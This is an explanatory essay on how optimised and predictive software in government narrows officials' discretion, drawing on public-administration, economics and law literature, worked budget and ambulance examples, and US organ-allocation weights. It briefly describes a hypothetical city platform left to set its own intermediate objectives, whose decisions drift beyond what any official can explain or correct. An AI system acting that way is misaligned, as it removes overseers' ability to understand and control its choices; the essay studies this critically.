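# Human discretion under optimised systems in government: when a right to decide becomes a formality

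## Decision rights, discretion and what an optimised system does

Governments use software to score applicants, flag suspected fraud, allocate scarce places and draw up plans. The law often still reserves the final decision for a person, such as an official who signs a grant or a minister who approves a plan. A decision right is this recognised authority to settle a matter. Scholars of public administration, economists, lawyers and philosophers have asked what a decision right is worth once software has already worked out the result, and at what point exercising it becomes a formality.

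Computers were reducing officials' discretion before governments used machine learning. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how this happened at the Dutch student-grants office. Officials there once decided who was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and how much to give them. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts, rang students to ask how they were getting on, and could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, which left officials less room for judgement each time. By the early 1980s the computer calculated the grant and an official accepted or rejected it, which by Bovens and Zouridis's account mostly meant pressing a button to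 accept.

Pressing the button was legally a decision, since the official remained responsible for assessing the application. Whether it changed anything for students depends on facts that aren't in any statute: how often officials rejected a calculated grant, whether they had the time and the case file they needed to find a reason, and what happened to the application after a rejection.

### Discretion, and where it went

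Discretion is not the same thing as a decision right. It is room to choose among several lawful courses of action. A registrar who must enter every valid birth certificate holds a decision right and has almost no discretion. (The word has other senses too; Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, surveyed its use in law and other disciplines and found a many-sided concept.)

The classic account of discretion in government is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky. It studied public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion in their work, such as teachers, police officers, social workers and judges. Legislators and senior administrators set benefit levels and eligibility categories, but police officers choose whom to arrest and clerks choose how to read a form. Lipsky argued that these choices, added together, are the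 policy that citizens experience. Adding rules does not necessarily reduce this discretion. American welfare regulations, for example, were so long and changed so often that staff could only apply them selectively.

Lipsky thought discretion would last, partly because the work is too complicated for a script and partly because people want officials to respond to individual circumstances. Staff also defend it. In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to integrate its projects racially, told employees to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy ratios. A very small program could have applied that rule, but the employees largely defeated it. They coached favoured applicants on how to qualify as emergencies and mislaid other people's files, while project managers failed to report vacancies. The main beneficiaries were elderly poor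 whites, the authority's traditional clientele. Discretion kept segregation going in this case, so it is not always a humane corrective.

Software prevents most of these evasions. After a new Student Finance Act in 1986, Dutch staff typed in forms and the computer produced and printed the decision. A person looked at the case only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call the stage at which officials work through a screen "screen-level bureaucracy" and the stage at which nobody handles ordinary cases "system-level bureaucracy". Whoever turns the statute into code still has discretion, because they choose what a vague term means and which definition of income applies. For instance, designers at the grants office had to decide how the algorithm would apply the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court rejected their interpretation.

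Automation helps by keeping details such as whether an applicant can sew out of decisions. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in comparable agencies where expert systems greatly improved the legal quality of decisions. But exceptions for single hard cases become harder to make. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, writes that a frontline official could soften a rule for one person, whereas softening a coded rule means redesigning the system.

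*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) revisits the thesis and reports that software alone settled 77% of Dutch child-benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the country's 11 million annual tax returns. It limits the thesis to large agencies that process routine cases, and it also reports evidence against it. Inspectors working under electronic enforcement systems behaved strategically to protect their room for judgement, and in complicated areas of law officials could still influence a result through what they typed in. Jorna and Wagenaar concluded in 2007 that automation had hidden frontline discretion without moving it. Formal powers had not changed. A minister or senior manager still had to approve each new application that the engineers proposed, though that approval, like the grant officer's, may be a formality.

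### Formal and real authority

The economic model in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the model, information determines whether the person with formal authority also has real authority.

A superior and a subordinate must pick one project from several that look alike until someone investigates. At least one would be very bad for the superior, so she will not choose blind. She learns the facts with probability $E$, at a cost that rises with $E$; the subordinate learns them with probability $e$ and then proposes his own favourite. If she knows the facts, she picks her best project, worth $B$ to her. If she does not, she approves his proposal, because it is worth something to her on average and a guess of her own might be disastrous. Her expected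 payoff is

$$E B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E),$$

where $g(E)$ is the cost of finding out and $\alpha$ measures how well his favourite serves her. In the simplest version $\alpha$ is the probability that they both prefer the same project. Whenever she approves without knowing, he has real authority and she has only the formal kind.

The subordinate could be replaced by software that always has a proposal ready ($e=1$) and agrees with the official 95% of the time. In 1,000 cases, there are then 50 in which she would choose differently if she knew the facts. If she has time to investigate one case in ten, and cannot tell in advance where the disagreements lie, she will sign all 1,000 decisions but change only about five. She also has little reason to check more, because in the model the benefit of a little more checking is $(1-\alpha e)B$, which here is a twentieth of $B$ and shrinks further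 as the software improves.

The analogy is limited because software lacks the motives of Aghion and Tirole's subordinate, who cares about his career and private benefits and works less hard if he expects his superior to overrule him. Any gap between the software's proposals and the official's aims therefore comes from the people who wrote its objective, chose its data or sold it. The effort problem still applies to the staff who work with the system. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) cites work showing that a manager may decline to delegate to a more accurate AI because workers would then stop investing in their own judgement.

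Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to commercial AI advisers. Park argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority, even where managers keep formal sign-off. Using constructed business scenarios, Park compared versions of an open-weight language model before and after alignment training, in which a developer tunes a model towards chosen values. The tuned version was substantially less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances of a case legitimately called for it. The experiments did not use government files, but they suggest that part of the real authority may rest with a vendor whom neither the official nor the agency can instruct.

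Formal authority can still be useful to a superior who is poorly informed. Aghion and Tirole note an exception in which one of the plausible projects would leave the superior worse off than doing nothing. She can then withhold approval until the subordinate proves that he is proposing a different project. An official who understands very little of a plan can still demand evidence about the risk she fears most, provided that doing nothing is tolerable.

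### Rules, predictions and plans

How far a system's proposal determines the decision also depends on what the software does. The Dutch grant system automated a statutory rule that implied an amount from the facts, so an official could in principle check the result with a calculator.

Other systems predict a risk, such as the chance that a claim is fraudulent or that a child will come to harm. A prediction estimates something unknown and leaves the response open. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on keeping prediction, recommendation, decision and execution separate. This is useful here because a family with a high risk score might get a visit, an offer of childcare or nothing.

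An optimised system selects the action itself. Suppose a regional health authority has 40 ambulances and 12 stations. The decision variables are the quantities the plan must fix, here the number of ambulances at each station. The objective is what the plan should achieve, such as the lowest possible average response time, and the objective function is the formula that scores each plan. Constraints are conditions that every acceptable plan must meet. In this example, the numbers must add up to 40 and every station must have at least one ambulance. The plans that meet every constraint make up the feasible set, which contains about 1.7 billion plans with only these two constraints. The software searches this set and gives the director one plan.

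The director cannot check that plan against a statute, because no law sets the number of ambulances at station seven. She also cannot treat it as one opinion about one case, because sending another ambulance to a remote valley means taking it from somewhere else, and she will probably need the software to find out what effect that would have. If she thinks average response time was the wrong goal, since the average can be low even when people in the valley wait a very long time, a box marked "approve" gives her no way to say so.

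This is why the worry that an official's signature is a formality is strongest for optimised plans, although the best-known government systems seem mostly to make predictions. That impression comes from published cases, not a count. Dedyaev's American cases include fraud detection, family screening and homelessness prevention. The distinction between predictions and plans is also not sharp, because an agency turns a prediction into an instruction when it orders an investigation of any case above a certain score.

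Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, make a similar distinction between automating tasks and optimising policy, and warn against overstating it. In their thought experiment, the state uses AI to keep adjusting tax policy to reduce inequality. They think such a system is possible, but that even if it worked as intended, it would push aside political values that its objective left out. They also see a benefit in having to write the objective down, because citizens and legislators can then argue about it.

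### Degrees of formality

Designers and regulators often describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop" of machine operation. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act on a case until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. A human over the loop leaves individual cases alone, sets the objective and the limits, and reviews results. (Usage is loose, and some writers say "over" where others say "on".)

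A person's position in a process is a poor guide to how much control they have. The grant officer of the early 1980s was involved in every application, while the designers of the travel-expense algorithm handled none but shaped all those it covered. What the person can do from that position matters more. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risk, lists adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) adds the power to request further checks or escalate, and warns that approval may otherwise become a formality, particularly under automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) says that meaningful human control, a standard first debated for weapons, requires that human choices truly shape the outcome.

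All of these are matters of degree. Lipsky called discretion a relative concept, and the Dutch grant officers lost theirs gradually over two decades, until their decisions were a formality. Discretion can decline in several ways, often in combination.

Options can narrow before the official sees them. Ji (2026) observes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that need becomes a predicted cost and merit becomes a score before anyone makes a final decision. Ji's argument is philosophical and mainly concerns the people subject to these decisions, but the same narrowing affects an official who sees only the score.

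Overruling a decision can itself do harm. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who can stop a project only after it has started, when stopping it does more harm than a small mistake but less than a big one. She therefore overrules only the big mistakes, though she has the formal power to overrule the small ones too.

Software can select information before it reaches an official. Dutch tax officials examine by hand the returns that fraud-risk rules in the software have set aside, so those rules determine where officials use their judgement.

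Alternatives can also disappear as staff leave and the law is changed to fit the automated system. Under the old Dutch system for traffic fines, the public prosecutor might lower a fine if the driver showed convincingly that a road sign had been missing. Bovens and Zouridis report that under the automated system, which began in 1990, the law no longer allowed this reduction and the agency had no means of making one.

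## How an objective and its constraints narrow the choice before anyone decides

Suppose a council has £10 million to divide among three programmes, A, B and C. The law requires at least £4 million for A, £3 million for B and £2 million for C. The finance director has the right to decide the split, and she signs off all £10 million. But the minimums take up £9 million, so she only decides where the last £1 million goes.

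Every way of splitting £10 million three ways is a point in a triangle, and each corner of the triangle gives everything to one programme. The minimums leave a smaller triangle of the same shape. Its sides are a tenth as long, because £1 million is free instead of £10 million, so its area is a hundredth as large. The feasible set is therefore 1% of what it would be with no minimums. (Area is a crude measure of choice. It counts every plan equally, including absurd ones that give every penny to C, and ignores whether anybody wanted the plans that have gone.)

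No software has come into it yet. Suppose the council's analysts now estimate that each million spent on A brings 5 points of benefit, each million on B brings 4 and each million on C brings 3. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the amounts in millions, the software has to make

$$5a+4b+3c$$

as large as possible, subject to $a+b+c=10$, $a\ge 4$, $b\ge 3$ and $c\ge 2$. A brings the most per million, so the free million goes there. The best plan is (5, 3, 2), which scores $25+12+6=43$. The worst plan that the law allows is (4, 3, 3), which scores 41.

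If the director may still choose any lawful plan, the software has cost her nothing. She has a recommendation and can ignore it. But suppose the council also adopts a value-for-money rule and accepts only plans that score within 1% of the best. These plans are the near-optimal set: all feasible plans whose score falls short of the best by no more than a chosen margin. If she gives $y$ million of the free money to B and $z$ million to C, the score is $43-y-2z$, so the rule requires

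$$y+2z\le 0.43.$$

She can give B up to £430,000, or C up to £215,000, or a smaller amount to each. These options make up about 9% of the feasible set, which was itself 1% of the original triangle, so fewer than one in a thousand of the original splits remain. Software can generate contrasting plans from this set for her to compare, but she can't approve anything outside it.

The result is very sensitive to the margin. At 2%, about 37% of the feasible set remains, and at 5% all of it does. The result also depends on whether the council takes the percentage from all 43 points or only from the 5 that the free million can earn, since the minimums guarantee the other 38 whatever the director does. If the council took its 1% from the 5 points, she could give B at most £50,000, and only about 0.1% of the feasible set would remain. Both are reasonable readings of "within 1% of the best", and whoever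 sets up the spreadsheet has to pick one.

### Changing the weights

If the weights are swapped, so that A brings 4 points per million and B brings 5, the free million goes to B and the best plan becomes (4, 4, 2), which scores 42. The old best plan now scores 41, about 2.4% less, so the 1% rule excludes it. No plan passes the rule under both sets of weights. The director can therefore no longer approve any plan she could have approved before the swap, even though her budget, the legal minimums and her authority to sign are unchanged.

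That person might have changed their mind about what matters, or might just have read a new evaluation of programme A. An optimiser can magnify errors in estimates of what a programme achieves. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) cites a finding from finance that standard portfolio optimisers put too much money into the assets whose returns analysts have estimated least accurately. The budget has the same weakness, since a programme with an inflated estimate rises to the top of the ranking and gets the money. If a million spent on A actually brings 3.9 points, not 5, the free million should have gone to B.

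The choice of weights also affects the results of larger models. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) searched for the best package of AI policies while varying the weights on harm reduction, cost and public preferences. The best package tended to contain only one or two fairly cheap, popular measures when the weights were equal, but it contained by far the most measures of any run when all the weight was on reducing harm.

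The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the quantity it multiplies, so changing the weights openly or trying many sets of them doesn't remove the problem. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) examines a planning benchmark that adds up eleven weighted quantities, among them unmet need, corruption and administrative cost. The benchmark draws its weights at random, which allows for disagreement about them, but nobody has established that one unit of corruption is as bad as one unit of administrative cost. If one quantity ranges from 0 to 1 and another barely moves, the first will dominate the total even when their weights are equal on average. Whoever chose the units has then made a value judgement, possibly without knowing it.

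### What a constraint costs

Each constraint in a problem like the council's has a shadow price, the change in the best score when its limit moves by one unit. In an example from Brown University's *Lecture 10* (2022), raising a limit from 5 to 6 lifts the best score from 8 to 10, so the shadow price is 2.

In the council's original problem, cutting C's minimum from £2 million to £1 million would free £1 million for A. The plan would lose 3 points from C and gain 5 from A, so the shadow price of C's minimum is 2. By the same reasoning, the shadow price of B's minimum is 1, and adding £1 million to the total budget would gain 5 points. A's minimum has a shadow price of zero because A gets more than its legal minimum.

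These prices show where the decision is made. The best and worst lawful plans are only 2 points apart, so a legislator who moves C's minimum by £1 million changes the best score by as much as the director could with her whole free million. If the legislature abolished A's minimum, which has a price of zero, the director would gain discretion only on paper as long as the 1% rule stands. The feasible set would become 25 times larger, but the best plan and the near-optimal set would stay the same, because every plan within 1% of the best already gives A well over £4 million.

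A shadow price alone doesn't justify relaxing the constraint. It is a rate of change, as the Brown lecture explains, and may not hold for large changes. Withdrawing the first million from a real programme might trim some overheads, but withdrawing the next might close the service. The shadow price is also measured in the council's own points. If legislators protected C because its benefits are hard to measure, the analysts have probably scored C too low, and that error also inflates the shadow price of protecting it.

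### Values inside the model

The weights, the minimums and the margin determine much of this budget decision, so it makes sense to ask who chose them before asking whether the director was free to disagree. The legislature set the minimums, analysts estimated the weights, and the margin might have come from a committee, a consultant or a default setting in the software.

An optimisation model involves choices beyond its numbers. Laufer and colleagues find value judgements, often unstated, in each part of such a model, including the decision variables. The council's model has three amounts and a fixed total, which leaves out a tax rise, a fourth programme and a better way of running programme B. The director may have the legal power to propose all of these, but none of them will appear among the plans on her screen.

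Modellers must also decide whether to put a value in the objective or the constraints. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a city that wants transport to reach poor neighbourhoods without overspending. It could contract private firms, which maximise profit subject to a required level of service, or run a public agency that maximises access subject to a budget. Both arrangements include access and cost, but they can produce very different bus networks, because the best solution tends to lie on the constraint. A firm that must provide a certain level of service to poor neighbourhoods will provide that level and no more. In the council's plan, likewise, B and C get £3 million and £2 million, exactly the minimums the legislature set.

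Constraints can also rule out good plans. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) treats complying with norms as constraint satisfaction and promoting values as optimisation. It warns that setting limits on what is acceptable may exclude high-value options, so somebody has to evaluate the constraints too. Without its minimums, the council could score 50 by giving everything to A. Most people would be glad that the minimums prevent this, but their view would rest on a judgement about B and C that the score doesn't include.

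Choosing how to measure something involves further judgements. Laufer and colleagues describe a widely used American algorithm for distributing health services that used patients' predicted future costs as a stand-in for their needs. Because Black patients had historically received less access to care, the system recommended too few of them for extra help. A hospital manager could have reviewed its recommendations one by one for a long time without noticing this.

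Somebody who already knows which decision they want can also work backwards from it. Laufer and colleagues point out that any decision can be the solution to some optimisation problem if the modeller restricts the feasible set enough and chooses a suitable objective. A councillor who wants the free million to go to C need only get C's minimum raised to £3 million. The software will then correctly report that (4, 3, 3) is optimal, because no other lawful plan exists. Laufer and colleagues object to people calling a decision "optimal" as if that justified it, without stating for which goal and among which options, though they don't think that modelling choices are always suspect.

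### When the system works as intended

If the important choices come early, a human check at the end may look for accountability in the wrong place. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, calls this mistake the "oversight fallacy". Governments respond to worries about algorithms with more documentation and more reviewers, on the assumption that bad outcomes come from malfunctions. Santoro, a professor of management, argues that many bad outcomes come from systems that do exactly what their designers specified. Officials then approve outputs without seeing the weights and assumptions behind them. (Data & Society, a research institute, uses the same phrase for a different point. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) concerns AI agents, and recommends that organisations assign oversight only to people who have the time, training, authority and expertise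 to intervene.)

Santoro's main example is a hypothetical firm, Zenith Urban Intelligence, that sells a mid-sized city a platform to coordinate traffic, energy, sanitation, public safety and budgeting. After some early gains, the city lets the platform set its own intermediate objectives. Infrastructure investment drifts towards neighbourhoods that already do well. Police patrols go where recorded incidents are high, the extra officers record more incidents, and the new records appear to confirm the prediction. None of these decisions is clearly wrong by itself, and no official can fully explain how the system settled the trade-offs. Residents complain to their elected politicians, but the choices that matter were made when the system was designed and authorised.

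Santoro separates two kinds of error in such a system. Administrative errors include bad calibration and badly chosen data. Political errors occur when nobody with a mandate has decided how much equity to give up for efficiency, or which communities come first. An engineer can fix the calibration but has no authority to settle the trade-off between communities. Santoro's remedy of writing limits into a system before it goes live follows from this useful distinction.

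Santoro offers limited evidence for this diagnosis. The real examples are a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and adaptive traffic signals in Los Angeles and New York. These systems are much narrower than Zenith, and Santoro accepts that public administration has not fully adopted integrated platforms like it. The budget example shows that a reviewer's choice can shrink to almost nothing before the review starts, but not how often this happens in real governments.

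Mökander and Schroeder make this argument with a tax-policy thought experiment in which nothing goes wrong. The whole country agrees on the goal of reducing inequality. Policymakers define that goal, for example with the Gini index, a standard measure of how unequally incomes are spread. They also choose what the system may change, such as tax rates, exemptions and credits, and which data it may use. From then on, the system uses reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error guided by a numerical reward. It tries out policies on real taxpayers, observes how they respond and keeps revising. Because the system optimises only for the goal within its constraints, Mökander and Schroeder note that it would need some limit to stop it from making all incomes equal.

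Mökander and Schroeder interpret this system through Max Weber, the German sociologist who studied the growth of modern bureaucracy. Weber used "rationalisation" for a long process in which the most calculable and efficient means to a given end replace tradition and personal rule. In government, that meant trained officials applying impersonal rules to everyone. Weber thought such rule was efficient and treated people equally, but feared it would also become an "iron cage" with less and less room for individual freedom. Mökander and Schroeder see optimised policy as a continuation of this process, which is why they separate two complaints about government AI that people often confuse. The first is about systems that fail, for instance by discriminating or leaking private data, which better engineering and audits can help with, and the second is about systems that work "too well".

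The tax system is one of these. It would push aside values that its objective left out, such as freedom. It would also treat taxpayers as experimental subjects, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that citizens have obligations to each other that aren't just means to a target. And because it would learn to shape people's attitudes as well as their payments, it would affect the ends it was supposed to serve. This doesn't happen in the council example, where the weights might be wrong but don't change in response to the plan. Voters could keep the right to choose the tax system's objective while the system gradually altered what they wanted from it.

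How bad this would be depends partly on the assumption of a single agreed goal. Mökander and Schroeder admit that assumption is unrealistic and expect a real goal function to combine several measures. A country that cared about freedom and equality would try to put both into the objective, so the formula would weigh one against the other. But freedom is harder to measure than income, so it might still get a poor proxy or a small weight.

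### Old limits, public objectives and arbitrary power

One could object that officials have always worked within limits. Lipsky's clerks worked within benefit levels set by legislators, and finance directors have always had budgets. In the council example, the law removed 99% of the possible splits before anyone bought software. The software and the 1% rule then removed about 90% of what remained, so by this measure they narrowed the choice less than the law did.

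The reply is right about the minimums but weaker on the objective. A constraint gives the director no reason to prefer one permitted plan to another, as Laufer and colleagues observe, so she can still choose among them for her own reasons. An objective function ranks every plan against every other, and a narrow margin makes that ranking decisive. Legislators also usually vote on statutory minimums in public, whereas an unelected analyst may set a weight. This last difference would disappear if a council voted on its weights.

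Another reply is that people can debate an objective once somebody has written it down, as Mökander and Schroeder accept. Boston Review (2024) discusses a similar argument by Simons, who thinks that when institutions have to make design choices deliberately, collective decisions in general become more openly political, which can promote equality. A director who divided the money by instinct, for example, never had to say publicly that she valued A above B.

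Organ allocation in the United States is a good test of this reply because the weights are public. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national system, has ranked people waiting for lungs by a score out of 100 since 2023. Expected survival on the waiting list and expected survival after a transplant each counted for up to 25 points. Patient access, which favours children and past organ donors, counted for up to 25 more, biological disadvantages such as a hard-to-match blood type for up to 15, and efficient placement of the organ for up to 10. OPTN (2020) had earlier reported on an exercise to rank the factors for such scores, and public commenters generally supported the method.

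In October 2025 a federal health agency documented that the people who handle organs were departing from the ranking more often, so more organs were going to patients out of sequence. The board responded by changing the score. According to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), an emergency vote on 20 November raised the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15% and cut all the other weights in proportion, so each 25% weight became 23.61%. The aim was to shorten journeys and simplify logistics so that fewer organs would go out of sequence.

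The weights were published, but the public could comment on them only after the vote. In May 2026 comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, patients and transplant doctors asked the board to reverse the change. Several said the network's own lung committee had unanimously opposed it, though OPTN's paper doesn't report how the committee voted. A transplant recipient relayed a warning from patient groups that early modelling pointed to more deaths among high-risk people on the waiting list. The emergency rule lapses after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently.

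The board also replaced the formula that converts distance into points, a larger change that even careful readers of the weights could have missed. Under the old formulas, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor hospital scored about 1.3 points less than one 400 miles away. Under the new formula, the difference is 9 points. The weight on efficiency rose by half, while the penalty for this extra distance rose about sevenfold. Publication made a well-informed argument possible, but people needed the formulas as well as the percentages, and the board acted before hearing from them.

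The questions officials ask the public also matter. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should say what they want the whole system to achieve and let software work out the means, rather than compare one patient with another, as exercises of this kind have them do. The researchers asked each participant to make about 40 comparisons of outcomes and built a combined objective from the answers. On that objective, current American heart policy scored 0.66 and the researchers' optimised policy scored 0.95, relative to the best result possible with hindsight. The gap is big, but it depends on who took part and which outcomes the researchers showed them, because the objective came from the participants' answers.

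A third reply is that the loss of discretion may not be regrettable. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, start from the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that a person is unfree if their choices depend on somebody else's arbitrary will. On this view, a slave whose gentle master never interferes is still unfree. Officials with discretion have a little of the master's power. Sparks and Jayaram's example is the American rule that police may search people on "reasonable suspicion". The standard is vague and other authorities often defer to the officer who applied it, so a citizen in the street depends on that officer's judgement. Software has no will of its own, and nobody has to win its favour. The Boston housing clerks who mislaid applicants' files to get round a desegregation rule were using the kind of power that Sparks and Jayaram want to reduce.

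Sparks and Jayaram answer the objection that software carries out its designers' will by arguing that a general rule, fixed in advance, is still better than a new exercise of will in every case, because people at least know what to expect. They add conditions under which software would not simply pass on its designers' will: the people's representatives or their delegates put the system in place, citizens can contest its decisions, and it weighs only factors that everyone can accept. A bank's lending algorithm fails these conditions. So would the council's software, if the weights came from a consultant and nobody could challenge them.

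Sparks and Jayaram's argument fits the Dutch student grant better than the council's budget. A student who knows the rule can work out the grant, but the manager of programme C can't work out next year's allocation from C's own record, because it also depends on the estimates for A and B and on a margin that the council might change. Much of the predictability they value therefore disappears when software optimises a plan, although people are still free from an official's moods. Mökander and Schroeder agree with them about arbitrary power, but point out that uneven enforcement has also softened the law's effect on people. If a state pursued all of its policies with full efficiency, citizens might find that they disliked some of them.

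Sparks and Jayaram also admit some unease about their conclusion. People can blame an official who decides their case, and the official can feel it, which gives citizens a small influence over how the law treats them. Resenting a formula gives them no such influence, and its designer can often say, sometimes truthfully, that they didn't foresee the result. The manager of programme C could once have argued to the finance director for the whole free million. Under the 1% rule, the director can offer only £215,000, even if they fully agree with the manager.

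## Why a right to reject or override may change little

The 1% rule kept the finance director from approving most lawful plans. Suppose the council drops the rule and gives her a veto, so that the software proposes one split of the money and she accepts or rejects it. How much control she gains depends on the fallback, which is what happens if she rejects the proposal and nothing replaces it.

### Accept or reject

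Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) models this choice with local spending referendums in mind. Someone such as a school superintendent proposes a budget, residents vote yes or no, and the law fixes what the district spends if they vote no. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the proposer, whom they call the agenda setter, wants the largest budget that can pass and knows what the voters want. They also assume a single vote in which everyone takes part and decides independently.

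A single voter is enough to show how it works. Suppose her ideal budget is £5 million, and she dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the fallback is £1 million, a "no" leaves her £4 million away from her ideal. A budget of £9 million is also £4 million away, so she will accept anything up to £9 million. If the fallback is £4 million, a "no" costs her much less and her limit drops to £6 million. In general, if her ideal is $x$ and the fallback $f$ is below it, the largest proposal she accepts is

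$$p = 2x - f.$$

Every pound taken off the fallback adds a pound to what the setter can get. If the fallback is £5 million or more, the setter can't get more than the fallback.

Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one, as long as replacement is worthwhile. In their model, the worse the old bridge is, the more the department can spend. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department wins a vote for a new one that every voter thinks is too expensive.

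The ambulance director is in the voter's position. Suppose she thinks the central station should have five ambulances, and the software, which minimises average response time, proposes eight. If the old rota has expired and refusing the new one would leave the station with one ambulance, she signs, because eight is closer to her ideal than one is. If the old rota stays in force until she approves another, and it gives the station four ambulances, she refuses, though her legal power is the same as in the first case. If refusing would halt the service and leave the station with no ambulances, she would accept any number up to ten.

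Unlike a superintendent, software that only minimises response time does not fit its proposals to what the director will accept, and this helps her. If the fallback is four ambulances at the station, a setter who knew her preferences and wanted as many there as possible would offer six, which she would just about accept. The software proposes eight, and she refuses. But if a vendor adjusted the product to raise its approval rate, the proposals would move towards six, and the director might then take the fall in refusals as a sign that the software had improved.

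Romer and Rosenthal assume that the law sets the fallback and the setter can't change it. In an agency, the managers who buy the software may also decide whether to keep the old rota, and retiring it weakens the director's veto without changing her formal powers. Romer and Rosenthal doubted zero-base budgeting for the same reason. This reform, then before the US Congress, was meant to cut waste by reviewing federal programmes every five years as if they had no existing budget. But if most legislators are unwilling to lose a programme, the threat of a zero budget strengthens the agency that asks for the money. Romer and Rosenthal also found that most voters may be better off if the setter can raise some tax without their approval, because the service then survives a "no" vote. This suggests that automatically continuing the last acceptable plan may help the director more than a stronger right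 to refuse.

The 1978 paper also describes a possible test but doesn't carry it out. Oregon school districts needed a referendum to spend more than a legal limit, which grew by 6% a year from a base tied to each district's spending in 1916. In many districts the base was so low that a "no" vote meant no local money at all. The model predicts that, other things being equal, these districts would end up spending more than districts with a generous 1916 base.

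*Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) extends the model to a voter who is unsure of her ideal and dislikes errors in proportion to their square. With a fallback of zero, she accepts any proposal up to twice her average estimate. By the same algebra, the formula above still holds for other fallbacks if that average replaces $x$. A director who thinks the right number is equally likely to be three or seven therefore has the same limits as one who is sure it is five. If a forecast raises her average estimate from five to six, her limit rises by two.

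She may also be unable to tell what a proposal would do. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) studies a proposer who picks one policy from several that only he can see. In the paper's example, each policy is worth $x$ to him and $2-x$ to the person who must approve it, where $x$ is random and averages 1. A policy picked at random would benefit both on average, but he picks the one with the highest $x$. With three policies, the highest $x$ averages $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13\approx1.83$, so she still gains a little on average by approving whatever he proposes. With four, it averages about 2.08, so she would lose on average and should reject everything.

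If the reviewer has some chance of understanding a proposal, the proposer has a reason to moderate it. With eight policies and a one-in-four chance that she can evaluate the one he proposes, he offers something that benefits both of them about 84% of the time. But she approves only 34% of proposals overall, because when she can't evaluate one she usually has to assume the worst. A high rejection rate is poor evidence that a reviewer is in control, because she may be rejecting good plans that she can't recognise. Offering a menu can help both sides if it includes enough of the available policies, though Ali and colleagues find that a narrow menu can make approval even less likely. An optimiser doesn't act strategically like the proposer in their model, but it does search a very large set of plans for the highest score. If that score rises at the official's expense, more searching makes the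 selected plan worse for her.

### When departing from a recommendation has a cost

An override gives an official more power than a veto because she can replace the recommendation with her own decision, instead of accepting whatever outcome follows a rejection. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) explains why she might still follow a recommendation she disagrees with. In the paper's model, a recommendation provides information, but it also acts as a default, and departing from it can itself leave her worse off.

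Their main example is a judge who must either detain a defendant or release him on bail. Suppose detaining someone who would have caused no trouble does 1 unit of harm, and releasing someone who reoffends or fails to appear does 3. Let $q$ be the judge's estimate of the risk after taking the recommendation into account. Detention then has an expected harm of $1-q$ and release $3q$, so she should release anyone whose risk is at most 25%.

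Now suppose the algorithm recommends detention and any departure from it costs the judge $d$, perhaps in paperwork or awkward questions. She releases the defendant only if

$$(1-q)-3q>d.$$

The left side is the expected gain from overriding, which goes mostly to the defendant, and the right side is the judge's own loss from departing. If $d$ is 0.5, she releases only defendants with a risk below 12.5%. A defendant with a 20% risk stays in jail, because the expected gain from releasing him is 0.2 and the judge's loss is 0.5. She signs the detention order even though she has the authority to release him and believes that release is better.

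This flat cost is an extension of the model. In the main version, the judge incurs an extra loss only if she departs from the recommendation and is wrong. If a wrongful release against advice adds $\Delta$ to her loss, she releases when $q$ is at most $1/(4+\Delta)$, so a $\Delta$ of 4 also gives 12.5%. When she is certain that a defendant is harmless, she will release against advice in the main version, but will detain if she faces a flat cost above 1.

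McLaughlin and Spiess trace these costs to institutions and to psychology. A doctor who causes harm after departing from accepted practice may face a malpractice suit. People also tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains, and may treat the recommended action as the point from which they measure both. If losses count double, $\Delta$ is 3 in the bail example and the threshold falls to one in seven. The costs are often lopsided, too. A judge who releases somebody against advice may end up in the news, but nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done outside. (McLaughlin and Spiess cite a study by Albright which found that recommendations change how judges weigh risks in real bail decisions.)

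The first result is that officials follow recommendations more closely as the burden of departing from them rises, and decisions get worse because officials use less of what only they know. In some settings, any recommendation leads to worse decisions than none. This can happen when the burden is high and the algorithm has much less information than the official, who then follows poor advice over her own better information.

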